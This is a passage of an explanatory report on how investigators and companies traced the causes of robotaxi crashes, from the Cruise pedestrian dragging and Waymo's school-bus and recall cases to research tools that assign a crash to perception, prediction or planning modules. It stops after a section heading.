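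Exponent concluded that the root cause of the car's movement after impact was that it mistook the crash for a side collision. It listed the inaccurate track and the mislabeled map as contributing factors. Its account suggests that correcting any one of these errors would have prevented the dragging. With an accurate track, the car would presumably have made an emergency stop. With an accurate map, it could have treated the crash as a side collision and still remained stopped.

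Cruise had decided that after some collisions, including some with people, the car could move before any human had checked the scene. Exponent did not list that rule as a cause. Koopman considers it a basic safety flaw, since maps and tracks will always contain some errors and the car had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. He suggests that Cruise may have wanted to avoid more complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic, though he has no document showing this. Exponent reviewed Cruise's reasons for where its cars could pull over, but that passage is redacted. Its assignment also excluded Cruise's safety culture and overall safety systems. The NTSB examined those subjects at Uber, which let it trace the Tempe crash to decisions by Uber's managers.

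### What the records ruled out

The software's label for the woman was unstable, and it had stopped recognizing her as a pedestrian before the car drove off with her underneath. The unstable label is therefore a possible cause of the dragging, but this sequence alone doesn't establish that the car would have stayed still if the software had recognized her as a person.

Exponent could exclude this because the collision detection system sorted objects into only two groups. The first contained motor vehicles and other large objects. The second contained small objects, vulnerable road users (people on the road who are not inside a vehicle), and anything the software had failed to identify. A steady "pedestrian" label would therefore have led to the same response as no label, provided the software still placed the impact on the side.

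Investigators could reach this conclusion from the logged labels and the rule that used them, without looking inside a neural network or re-simulating the crash. The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for the Tempe crash, where the label did affect what the car did because Uber's software made different predictions for a pedestrian and an "other" object.

The exclusion applies only to the dragging. The label and the track both came from perception, so whatever disturbed one may also have disturbed the other. Exponent's finding also leaves open whether steadier recognition would have made the car brake sooner before the first impact. The car did brake for something it could not identify, because its software treated the occupied space ahead as a possible person. Koopman counts this among the things that went right.

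Remote workers could not have caused or prevented the pull-over. The car was moving again 1.83 seconds after it touched the woman, and workers in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds, when it was already dragging her. The morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer preparing to brief NHTSA had proposed a different explanation, that remote assistance had rated the crash a minor collision, for which the designed response was to pull over.

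Exponent also found no failure in the sensors, the computers or the parts that steer and brake the car. The last of the car's 19 maintenance work orders was from the morning of the crash, when technicians recalibrated the right front camera after the car signaled that it was needed. Their tests confirmed that the problem was gone. Exponent found no software fault either, by which it evidently meant a malfunction. The software did what Cruise had designed it to do with the information it had. Koopman notes that engineers call this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning that nothing breaks but the design cannot handle the situation.

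### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that a braking command sent 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi first hit the woman would have prevented contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before that impact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react and still stop in time. The robotaxi's braking would not have changed where she landed. These figures make it hard to accept Exponent's conclusion that the impact may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Exponent may have had a slower reaction in mind, but the public version of its report doesn't explain how the two statements fit together.

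The calculation is less damning if the software had no reason to act until the woman was in the car's own lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before impact, just when the command had to go out. Koopman is right that the laws of physics allowed the car to stop, but only with an instant response. Koopman (2024) acknowledges in a companion article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, that reasonable readers may think some delay unavoidable, but argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

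The software took 0.53 seconds, and the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her. Exponent agreed that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe but did not calculate by how much. Its other figures allow an estimate. It put the time needed to stop from about this speed at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which implies a deceleration of roughly 7 m/s². The 0.78-second limit then implies that the brakes take about a fifth of a second to respond. Calculating with these two values also gives the half mile per hour that the car lost before impact. By this estimate, if the command had gone out half a second before impact, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 18.6.

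Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her, which is probably right for most drivers, though its calculation has a flaw. It added braking time to the 2 to 3 seconds that drivers typically take to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The shortest total, 3.1 seconds, is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But this comparison treats a braking car as if it kept moving at full speed, which also seems to be the flaw in the NTSB's estimate for Tempe. By Exponent's own stopping calculation, a driver who braked within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped in time, and only a driver at the quick end of the typical range would have done so.

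Koopman also objects to the comparison because Exponent's report keeps changing the standard. It treats the robotaxi as a highly capable machine when explaining why it accelerated toward a pedestrian it was confident would be gone, but as an ordinary human driver when judging how fast it should have reacted. Developers often cite quick reactions as a reason robotaxis should be safer than people, so matching a typical driver's delay is a weak defense.

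Koopman places the first mistake much earlier, when the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. Its software had predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed, and he argues that the car may have broken this rule. Exponent did not list the acceleration among the causes. Its closest finding is that the car failed to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane again.

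Judging roughly from the speeds in the timeline, if the robotaxi had stayed at 13.5 mph instead of accelerating after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been about 13 meters from the eventual point of impact when she landed, rather than 6.55 meters. It would then have had around a second and a half to start braking. This is a judgment with hindsight, since the software had correctly predicted that she would get out of the way. But she was still in the crosswalk, with traffic blocking her on the far side, and a cautious driver might well have allowed for her turning back.

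At 1.9 seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. Exponent found that the software checked both paths against the robotaxi's own plan but did not account for the Nissan and the woman colliding with each other. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called handling such a case "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He replies that pedestrians thrown into another lane are quite foreseeable. A car can also slow down when someone nearby is about to be hit, without predicting where that person will land.

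### Where the explanation stops

Exponent called Cruise's prediction module "end-to-end deep learning-based", but the phrase describes only that module. The module turned object tracks and scene information into predicted paths, so the logs still recorded the network's inputs and outputs.

Those records showed that the software had not planned for a collision between the Nissan and the woman, because the network's output included the conflicting paths. They did not show how the network had arrived at any path. When the Nissan hit the woman, the software was not predicting that either of them would enter the robotaxi's lane. Exponent reported this without examining what in the network or its training led to the prediction. It said it had not had time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

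Only part of the reason the robotaxi lost track of the woman is known. Its body hid most of her from the lidar just before impact, but the tracking had become unreliable more than a second earlier, when she was still on the Nissan. The cameras captured her throughout. Koopman infers in *Lessons* that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car. This is plausible because the sight is so rare, but neither he nor Exponent cites the training data that could confirm it.

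Redactions make it hard to tell how much further Exponent went. They remove even the headings of two subsections, one in the analysis of the robotaxi's impact and one in the analysis of what it did afterward. The analysis of the Nissan's impact has a subsection in the same position on how the software interpreted events, so the hidden ones probably cover the same subject. Other redactions hide which direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her, and why the robotaxi briefly shifted to the right in its lane 4.6 seconds before it hit her. Koopman suggests that the shift may have been a response to her presence.

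Outside readers therefore know less about the labels in the Cruise crash than about those in the Tempe crash, for which the NTSB published every label change. They have the time of the last correct label and a general statement that labeling was intermittent before it. Koopman "optimistically" assumes that nothing behind the redactions contradicts the visible text. He also advises readers to presume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as they can.

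### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the driverless software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a defect in the collision detection system might make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The description matches Exponent's account of the error, which Exponent finished in December.

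Cruise used old driving data and extensive simulation to estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this defect once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance would be about 40 percent if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5 percent if it were one in 100 million. One crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it makes the lower rate harder to believe.

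Cruise also stated that with its software update the robotaxi "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". Engineers could test this by running the new software on the data recorded up to the impact and seeing how it responded, but Cruise did not describe any such test in its recall report.

It also left unclear what it had changed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the standard federal form for the same recall, lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". The remedy is an update to the collision detection system. The update could be a better way of locating an impact, or simply a rule that the car never moves after hitting something that might be a person. Either change would make Cruise's claim true, but neither would have prevented the first impact. The rule would protect people even when the track was wrong, while better impact location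 would depend on perception handling the next unusual case better than this one.

Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of them with injuries. It found that the Cruise car had tried to avoid the person in all five. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), attributes the claim about the update to Cruise and does not mention that the agency tested it. By then Cruise had ceased operations, and none of its software was running on public roads.

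## What have investigations of Waymo and other robotaxis found since then?

As of late November 2026, federal investigators had not published a cause for either of the two Waymo cases that have drawn the most attention: cars driving past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and a car hitting a child in Santa Monica. The most specific public accounts of robotaxi faults come from companies' recall reports on their own software. In some, the company names a component, and in a few it describes a rule, but Waymo has not explained in its reports what went wrong inside a neural network or in its training.

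### Why the cars drove past school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report. It thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

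Most of the known school bus cases come from Austin, Texas. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cited 19 cases documented by the city's school district and asked whether Waymo planned a recall. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road, according to a district letter described by The Robot Report. The numbers depend partly on how cases are detected. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car.

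Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature already existed, but the behavior appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. This fits the Atlanta case fairly well, since a car waiting near the front of the bus could plausibly seem to be in its way.

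Waymo identified the fault at two of the four levels of fault localization, the component (prediction) and the rule (clearing the way). By Waymo's account, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they probably had not simply failed to notice it. The violations required both the new predictions and the old rule. The rule had not produced this behavior before August, and the new predictions would not have caused them if the rule had ranked waiting for a school bus above clearing the way.

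Waymo's fix changed that ranking. This is probably more reliable than correcting the predictions, since it should work even when a prediction is wrong. But Waymo does not mention correcting the predictions as well, so the software may still be making the same prediction error in situations where other rules rely on them.

The report offers little evidence that outsiders can check. Engineers could have established the cause by running the same recordings through the old and new releases to see which one made the car drive off. Waymo says only that its engineers identified the behavior while analyzing an increase in such events, and that they validated the fix. It does not describe the change to the prediction method, so readers can't tell whether engineers rewrote a program, replaced a network or retrained one.

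Koopman writes that he would expect a system that uses end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, but that he does not know the root cause. Waymo attributes the behavior to a prediction that triggered a separate priority rule, which doesn't require end-to-end learning. Koopman also asks whether the behavior was old or new. By Waymo's account it was new, which raises a problem he had anticipated. The miles that Waymo's cars had driven safely on earlier software were weak evidence of how the new release would treat a school bus.

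### The violations that followed the fix

Waymo installed the update on its cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025. The school district counted five violations in November after Waymo had issued an update, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Some of those cars may not have received it yet. The latest of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect was from November 14, when the update was still going out. The software version on each car would show whether it had the update, and NHTSA asked for that information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

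A slow update doesn't explain the violations in later months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports further cases in December and January, and one from March 25 that the NTSB had added to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as aiming to find the causes of the later reported incidents, so the agency does not assume that they share the cause Waymo described in December.

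The fix may have had some effect even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, the period afterward was much longer, and by then people were looking out for Waymos near school buses. The rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus would be more informative. NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had, which would make it possible to calculate the rate for each software version. But the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

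Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure, since a car can pass a bus without being cited. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect did not lead to a citation, and the company found the event through its own monitoring.

### When a person gave the wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, nearly two months after the fix, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the agency may still change. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was picking up students in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo, which had no passengers, was in the left eastbound through lane and was the first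 vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo had sent a prompt to its remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

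In this case, the car moved after a person had given it a wrong answer, whereas the December recall concerned software that moved the car to clear the way for a bus. The software fix may have worked as Waymo described and still had no effect on this case. From the roadside, this violation looked like the earlier ones, in which a Waymo stopped for a bus and then set off too soon. A count of violations can't separate the two causes, so investigators need the record of each decision to drive on.

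An investigator searching the logs for the component that received a correct input and produced a wrong output might conclude that it was the agent. The agent's answer was wrong, but it's unclear whether the input was correct, because the preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent saw. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, so they could have blocked the view. A still picture or a very short clip might also have captured the flashing lights at a moment when they were dark. In the Cruise crash, remote staff received only short clips at first.

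The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" could answer either. The logged answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent missed the lights or mistook the school bus for a city bus.

Waymo could test this by showing the same images and prompt to other trained agents. If nearly all of them answered correctly, investigators would examine the original agent's attention or training. If many got it wrong, the fault would lie in the display or the question. Investigators can also interview the agent, as they interviewed the operator in Tempe.

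The record must also show why the car asked remote assistance about the bus. It had stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law if it had waited. The perception system may have been unsure about the bus or its lights, or a rule may have required a check with remote assistance whenever the car stopped for a possible school bus. The software may also have had trouble reconciling the stopped bus with the traffic driving past it. Shepardson reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the sequence of events and doesn't claim that one caused the other. Engineers would improve the detector in the first case, rewrite the rule in the second, and give less weight to what other drivers do in the third.

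It is also unclear how much the agent's "No" affected what the car did. The stop arms were still out as the car went by, so its cameras should have captured evidence that the answer was wrong. Either the software did not recognize the stop arms or it let the agent's answer override them. The logs could show which happened if they include the software's own estimate before and after the answer. If the answer overrode a correct detection, the rule that allowed this is partly at fault, however careless the agent was.

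NHTSA had raised some of these questions before the January incident. In an information request dated December 3, 2025, it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, and the criteria by which the software or a remote agent decides that the car may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote involvement, and for a rendering of each incident that shows the car's planned path beside the predicted paths of other road users. If those views did not make the driving fully interpretable, Waymo was to add others showing the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision. This is close to a request for fault localization, but Waymo decides which elements those were.

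So far, the public record of the January case identifies the wrong answer and the person who gave it, which locates the error at the component level. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. No public document identifies a faulty component, and there may not have been one. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and a school camera. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went to the front of it and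 crossed quickly behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once.

The two agencies describe the street differently. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it wrote that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB describes a line of cars waiting at a stop sign. This difference affects how easily a careful driver could have foreseen a child stepping out, although either scene calls for caution at school drop-off time.

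Waymo says the car detected the girl immediately and had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph when it hit her, according to Shepardson. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the initial speed and the braking but doesn't give the impact speed or the time of detection. The logs should contain both, and the time of detection would show whether the car detected her as quickly as Waymo claims.

If Waymo's figures are right, a car that began at 15 mph instead of 17 and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of her. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, as in the Tempe calculation, so in relative units slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. This is a rough calculation, not an agency finding, and it assumes steady braking.

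A 15-mph school zone on the street ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, and the Waymo was well within it. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones. If the agency finds fault, it may well be with how the car chooses its speed near schools rather than with perception or prediction. An engineer could have set that speed, or a network could have learned it from driving data, and the published documents don't indicate which.

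NHTSA is also examining what happened after the impact. The car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called 911. According to the NTSB, the car moved to the curb only after the agent later sent directions, and it waited there for the police. The Cruise robotaxi, by contrast, had moved off on its own.

### What companies name in their recall reports

In six recall reports filed between February 2024 and July 2026, including the one on school buses, Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank or entered "NR", as Cruise had after the dragging. Any information about where the fault lay is in the description of the defect, and these descriptions vary greatly in precision.

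The most precise finding concerns a wooden utility pole that an empty Waymo hit at low speed in May 2024 while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. The pole stood within the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. Perception had given it a low "damage score", which Waymo doesn't define but which presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

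Removing any one of the four conditions would have prevented the crash. Waymo's description identifies a perception output and a gap in the map, and shows how they combined, much as in the Cruise dragging. It doesn't explain why perception gave a solid wooden pole such a low score, and the answer may lie inside a neural network. Waymo updated both the software and the map.

Two collisions with the same pickup truck are better evidence of a prediction fault. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit it lightly, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit it too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, and Waymo (2024) attributes that error to a persistent mismatch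 between the orientations of the pickup and the tow truck.

A single error could come from a passing glitch, such as a reflection that interfered with a sensor. When two cars make the same error about the same object minutes apart, a systematic fault in the software they share is far more likely. The explanation also makes sense because a program that predicts vehicles will move in the direction they point would be wrong about this one, but Waymo doesn't say that its prediction software worked that way.

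Cruise explained its software's error in more detail when it recalled its cars in 2023, after one of them hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* mentions inaccurate predictions for such vehicles. In an attached report, Cruise explains that the software relied on the expected behavior of the front section after that section had become obstructed, and so began to brake too late. Cruise traced the fault to a release dated January 12, 2023. Knowing the release narrows the search because engineers can compare it with the previous version, but a release usually contains many changes, so they still have to find which one caused the fault.

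Other descriptions don't specify which component failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo attributes them to how its software detected the barrier or how it responded, which covers both perception and planning. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. The causes may have differed between collisions, but Waymo published no breakdown.

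The same ambiguity appears in a 2026 recall for freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning fault, "and/or" not recognizing the zone, which would be a perception fault. Waymo had logs from the seven cars and had restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes, so it may know more than it published. Because the update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, its success or failure couldn't show which fault had mattered.

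On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car on a 40-mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on higher-speed roads might slow without stopping for such water. Since the software had detected the hazard, the fault must lie in what it did next. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. This protects people but doesn't correct the software.

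Zoox, another robotaxi company, has described its faults in equally uneven detail. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles, and the summary of that recall in *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025) attributes the fault to inaccurate prediction when another vehicle approaches slowly from the side and stops. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* describes only the behavior, which was that cars crossed the lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), from July, describes software that may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, which again could be a fault in either perception or planning.

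One Zoox recall concerns a danger similar to the Cruise dragging. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) warns that a car that is stopped or barely moving might set off while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. Zoox attributes this to a loss of tracking, which is a perception fault. It argues that the risk does not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Cruise's car also had an impact detector and drove on anyway, so how much such a backup helps depends on what the car does while it waits for those staff.

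Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, 2026. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, after California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways for repeatedly entering construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June update had evidently not ended such incidents. Waymo attributed the new ones to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy.

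The other recall followed a crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a secondhand account of the filing, reports that the car stopped when an officer signaled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove forward and hit another vehicle. If that account is right, the perception system recognized the signal, but the software stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe similarly lost a pedestrian's history. Investigators could confirm this from logs of when the car registered the order to stop and when it dropped it, without looking inside a network.

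## How reliably can a crash be assigned to one module?

In its construction-zone recall, Waymo did not specify whether perception or planning had failed. Engineers who have the logs and the software can often settle such a question by experiment, and the answer is reliable if only one module erred. If several modules erred, the one they name may depend on the rule they use to choose. Researchers report high success rates for tools that pick the module automatically, but they have tested these tools mostly on simulated crashes with one known fault, which was seldom in perception.

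### Replacing one module's output

To test a module, engineers replace its output with the correct one, leave the other modules alone and re-simulate the crash. If the crash no longer happens, the module's error was necessary for it. They should first re-simulate the crash several times with nothing changed, because small differences in timing can alter the result. If the original software crashes in only seven runs out of ten, one run without a crash after the correction is weak evidence that the module's error was necessary.

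It is hard to assign a crash to one module because engineers have to decide what each module should have output, and planning has no single correct answer. For perception, a simulator provides the position of every object, but people have to label real recordings by hand. For prediction, engineers can use the paths that other road users took, but those people might have moved differently if the car had braked earlier.

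In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the test to Pylot, an open-source modular system, in the driving simulator CARLA. They searched for crashes in which only one module had erred during the half second before impact, and judged each module by the input it had received. For example, they did not blame prediction for a position error that came from perception, and they counted a planning error only if the planned path hit an object at the position given by the earlier modules. They then re-simulated each crash with the suspect module's output corrected. This prevented 89.2 percent of the crashes they had assigned to perception, 89.3 percent of those assigned to prediction, and all of those assigned to planning or control.

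The perfect score for planning and control is weak evidence because Wang and colleagues used immediate braking as the correct output for both. Immediate braking would also prevent many crashes that began with a perception error, so this test would attribute most crashes partly to planning.

Testing with perfect predictions has a similar flaw. Suppose a pedestrian standing at the curb suddenly steps out. The recorded path includes that step, so a planner that receives it will brake before she moves. No real prediction module could have given the planner that information. The test therefore identifies modules that could have prevented the crash if they had been perfect, though some of them may have performed as well as anyone could expect.

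### Three faults and one crash

In a hypothetical case, a modular car rounds a bend at 15 meters a second (34 mph), and a cyclist stopped in its lane comes into view 40 meters ahead. The perception module reports the cyclist 0.4 seconds late. For the next 0.4 seconds, the prediction module forecasts that the cyclist will keep riding. The planning module then takes another 0.4 seconds to confirm the hazard before it brakes.

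Without these faults, the car would travel 7.5 meters during a normal half-second response and 18.75 meters while braking at 6 m/s², for a total of 26.25 meters. Each fault adds 6 meters. With all three, the car needs 44.25 meters to stop and hits the cyclist at about 16 mph. With any one of them repaired, it needs 38.25 meters and stops in time.

When correcting any one module (perception, prediction or planning) prevents the crash in re-simulation, engineers will blame the module they test first, even though the evidence against the others is equally good.

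If the cyclist comes into view at 35 meters, repairing one module is no longer enough to prevent the crash. An engineer who repairs the modules one at a time will see a crash in every test and may conclude that none of them was at fault, although repairing any two would have prevented it.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, handles both cases. Engineers imagine repairing the modules one after another, in every possible order, and give the credit in each order to the repair that first prevents the crash. Three modules can be repaired in six orders. At 40 meters, the first repair always prevents the crash, and each module comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. At 35 meters the second repair prevents it, and the shares are the same. They become unequal if the faults differ in size:

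| Delay from perception, prediction and planning (seconds) | Cyclist first visible at | Repairs that prevent the crash | Credit for perception, prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 40 m | Any one | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 35 m | Any two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 40 m | Perception alone, or prediction and planning together | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The shares also depend on which candidates the engineers include. In the first case, taking the bend at 13 meters a second would have prevented the crash even with all three delays. If the engineers add the rule that set the speed to their list, each of the four candidates gets a quarter of the credit. The engineers can't use credit sharing to decide whether the rule belongs on the list. Adding it also doubles the number of combinations of repairs they have to simulate, from eight to sixteen.

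Crashes with several faults may be common. The Tempe crash and the Cruise dragging both involved more than one. Wang and colleagues examined 363 collisions that two existing crash-search programs had produced in Pylot. In 126 of them, only one module had an error. Most of the other 237 followed errors in several modules. These counts probably overstate how many crashes had several causes, because the study counted even small errors. A prediction error counted if it exceeded 0.1, on a scale close to meters for nearby objects, and an error of that size rarely causes a crash.

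### Why the size of an error is a poor guide

Wang and colleagues also added random errors to one module at a time in 100 successful drives. Prediction errors of up to 0.1 meters made about 1 percent of the drives fail, and errors of up to 1 meter made 45 percent fail. Distorting the outlines of detected objects by up to 50 percent made 19 percent fail on average, ranging from 9 to 29 percent over three repeats. Most drives with distorted outlines therefore ended safely, even though the perception errors would look serious in an interface log.

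Very small differences can also change the outcome. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, stopped behind two stationary vehicles although it had room to pass between them. Moving one vehicle 5 centimeters in the simulator was enough to make Apollo continue. A perception error of 5 centimeters would presumably have had the same effect.

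A perception error matters when it changes how the planner compares its options. Placing a parked truck 2 meters too far away may not affect the plan if the car will turn off before reaching it. But if a cyclist is placed 40 centimeters too far to the right, the planner may treat the lane as clear and keep the car at the same speed. Standard detection scores measure how well detected objects match real ones and mostly don't account for how errors affect the plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes a score that rates detection errors by their relevance to driving in each scene. People with no expertise agreed with this score significantly more often than with the standard ones.

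Engineers could instead check whether an error changed the car's path, but this can miss errors that matter. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) separates errors that leave the planner's comparison of options unchanged from errors that alter it, even if the car's behavior stays the same. Suppose a planner picks the option with the lowest penalty, and keeping its lane has a penalty of 10 while slowing down has a penalty of 14. An error that adds 3 to both penalties has no effect on the choice. An error that adds 3 only to keeping the lane leaves the car on the same path, but cuts the margin from 4 to 1. A later error that would otherwise have been harmless can then change the choice, and an investigator who compares only the paths will blame only the later error.

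*EMPERROR* (2024) describes a model that generates plausible detection errors and searches for those that push a planner toward a collision. This search can show which errors a planner is sensitive to, but an investigator still needs the car's log to know which of those errors occurred in a crash.

### Finding causes in a recording

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) looks for causes without re-simulating the crash, by reading the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged. It first discards stretches with no junction, crosswalk or nearby road user. In tests, this removed 62 percent of the frames and kept 94 percent of the critical ones. For the suspicious frames that remain, it plots the car's planned progress along its route against time and marks the places that other vehicles would block, once using Apollo's predictions and once using the vehicles' actual movements.

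ACAV makes its checks in a fixed order. If Apollo had decided to ignore the other vehicle, ACAV attributes the crash to a wrong priority. If the planned path avoids the vehicle's predicted position but runs into its real one, ACAV attributes the crash to a wrong trajectory prediction. It examines planning only if it finds no error in prediction, and then checks whether the car followed its plan. If prediction and planning both made errors over the same vehicle at the same moment, ACAV therefore attributes the crash to prediction.

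Sun and colleagues ran ACAV on 110 simulated Apollo crashes and found causal events in 103. ACAV reported 264 event types across those 103 crashes, an average of about 2.6 per crash. In all 103, a car failed to follow its planned path, because all the crashes happened in simulated rain or snow.

ACAV, which identifies the main cause of a crash, was tested on 1,206 crashes collected after eight faults were deliberately added to Apollo. Its precision was 100 percent, meaning that it was right whenever it named the added fault's type as the main cause. Its recall, the share of crashes caused by a type of fault that it correctly attributed to that type, was 95.97 percent for prediction faults and 82.56 percent for planning faults. In most of the 142 crashes it got wrong, ACAV had found several related events.

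Two of the injected faults were in prediction, six were in planning, and none were in perception. Some were blunt, such as one that made Apollo ignore every other road user. Faults like that last for most of a crash recording, which suits ACAV's test because Sun and colleagues took the main cause to be the event that lasted much longer than the others. But duration is a doubtful measure of importance. Cruise's software classified a frontal impact as a side impact in an instant, and the dragging followed from that.

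ACAV has no category for perception errors, and it treats the other vehicles' later recorded positions as correct. This could have partly worked for the Tempe crash, since the software seems to have located Elaine Herzberg fairly well while mislabeling her. ACAV might have identified the trajectory prediction as wrong, but not the label changes that caused it. In the Cruise dragging, the recorded position was wrong, so ACAV would have compared the car's plan with an incorrect position.

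### Changing the scene and the settings

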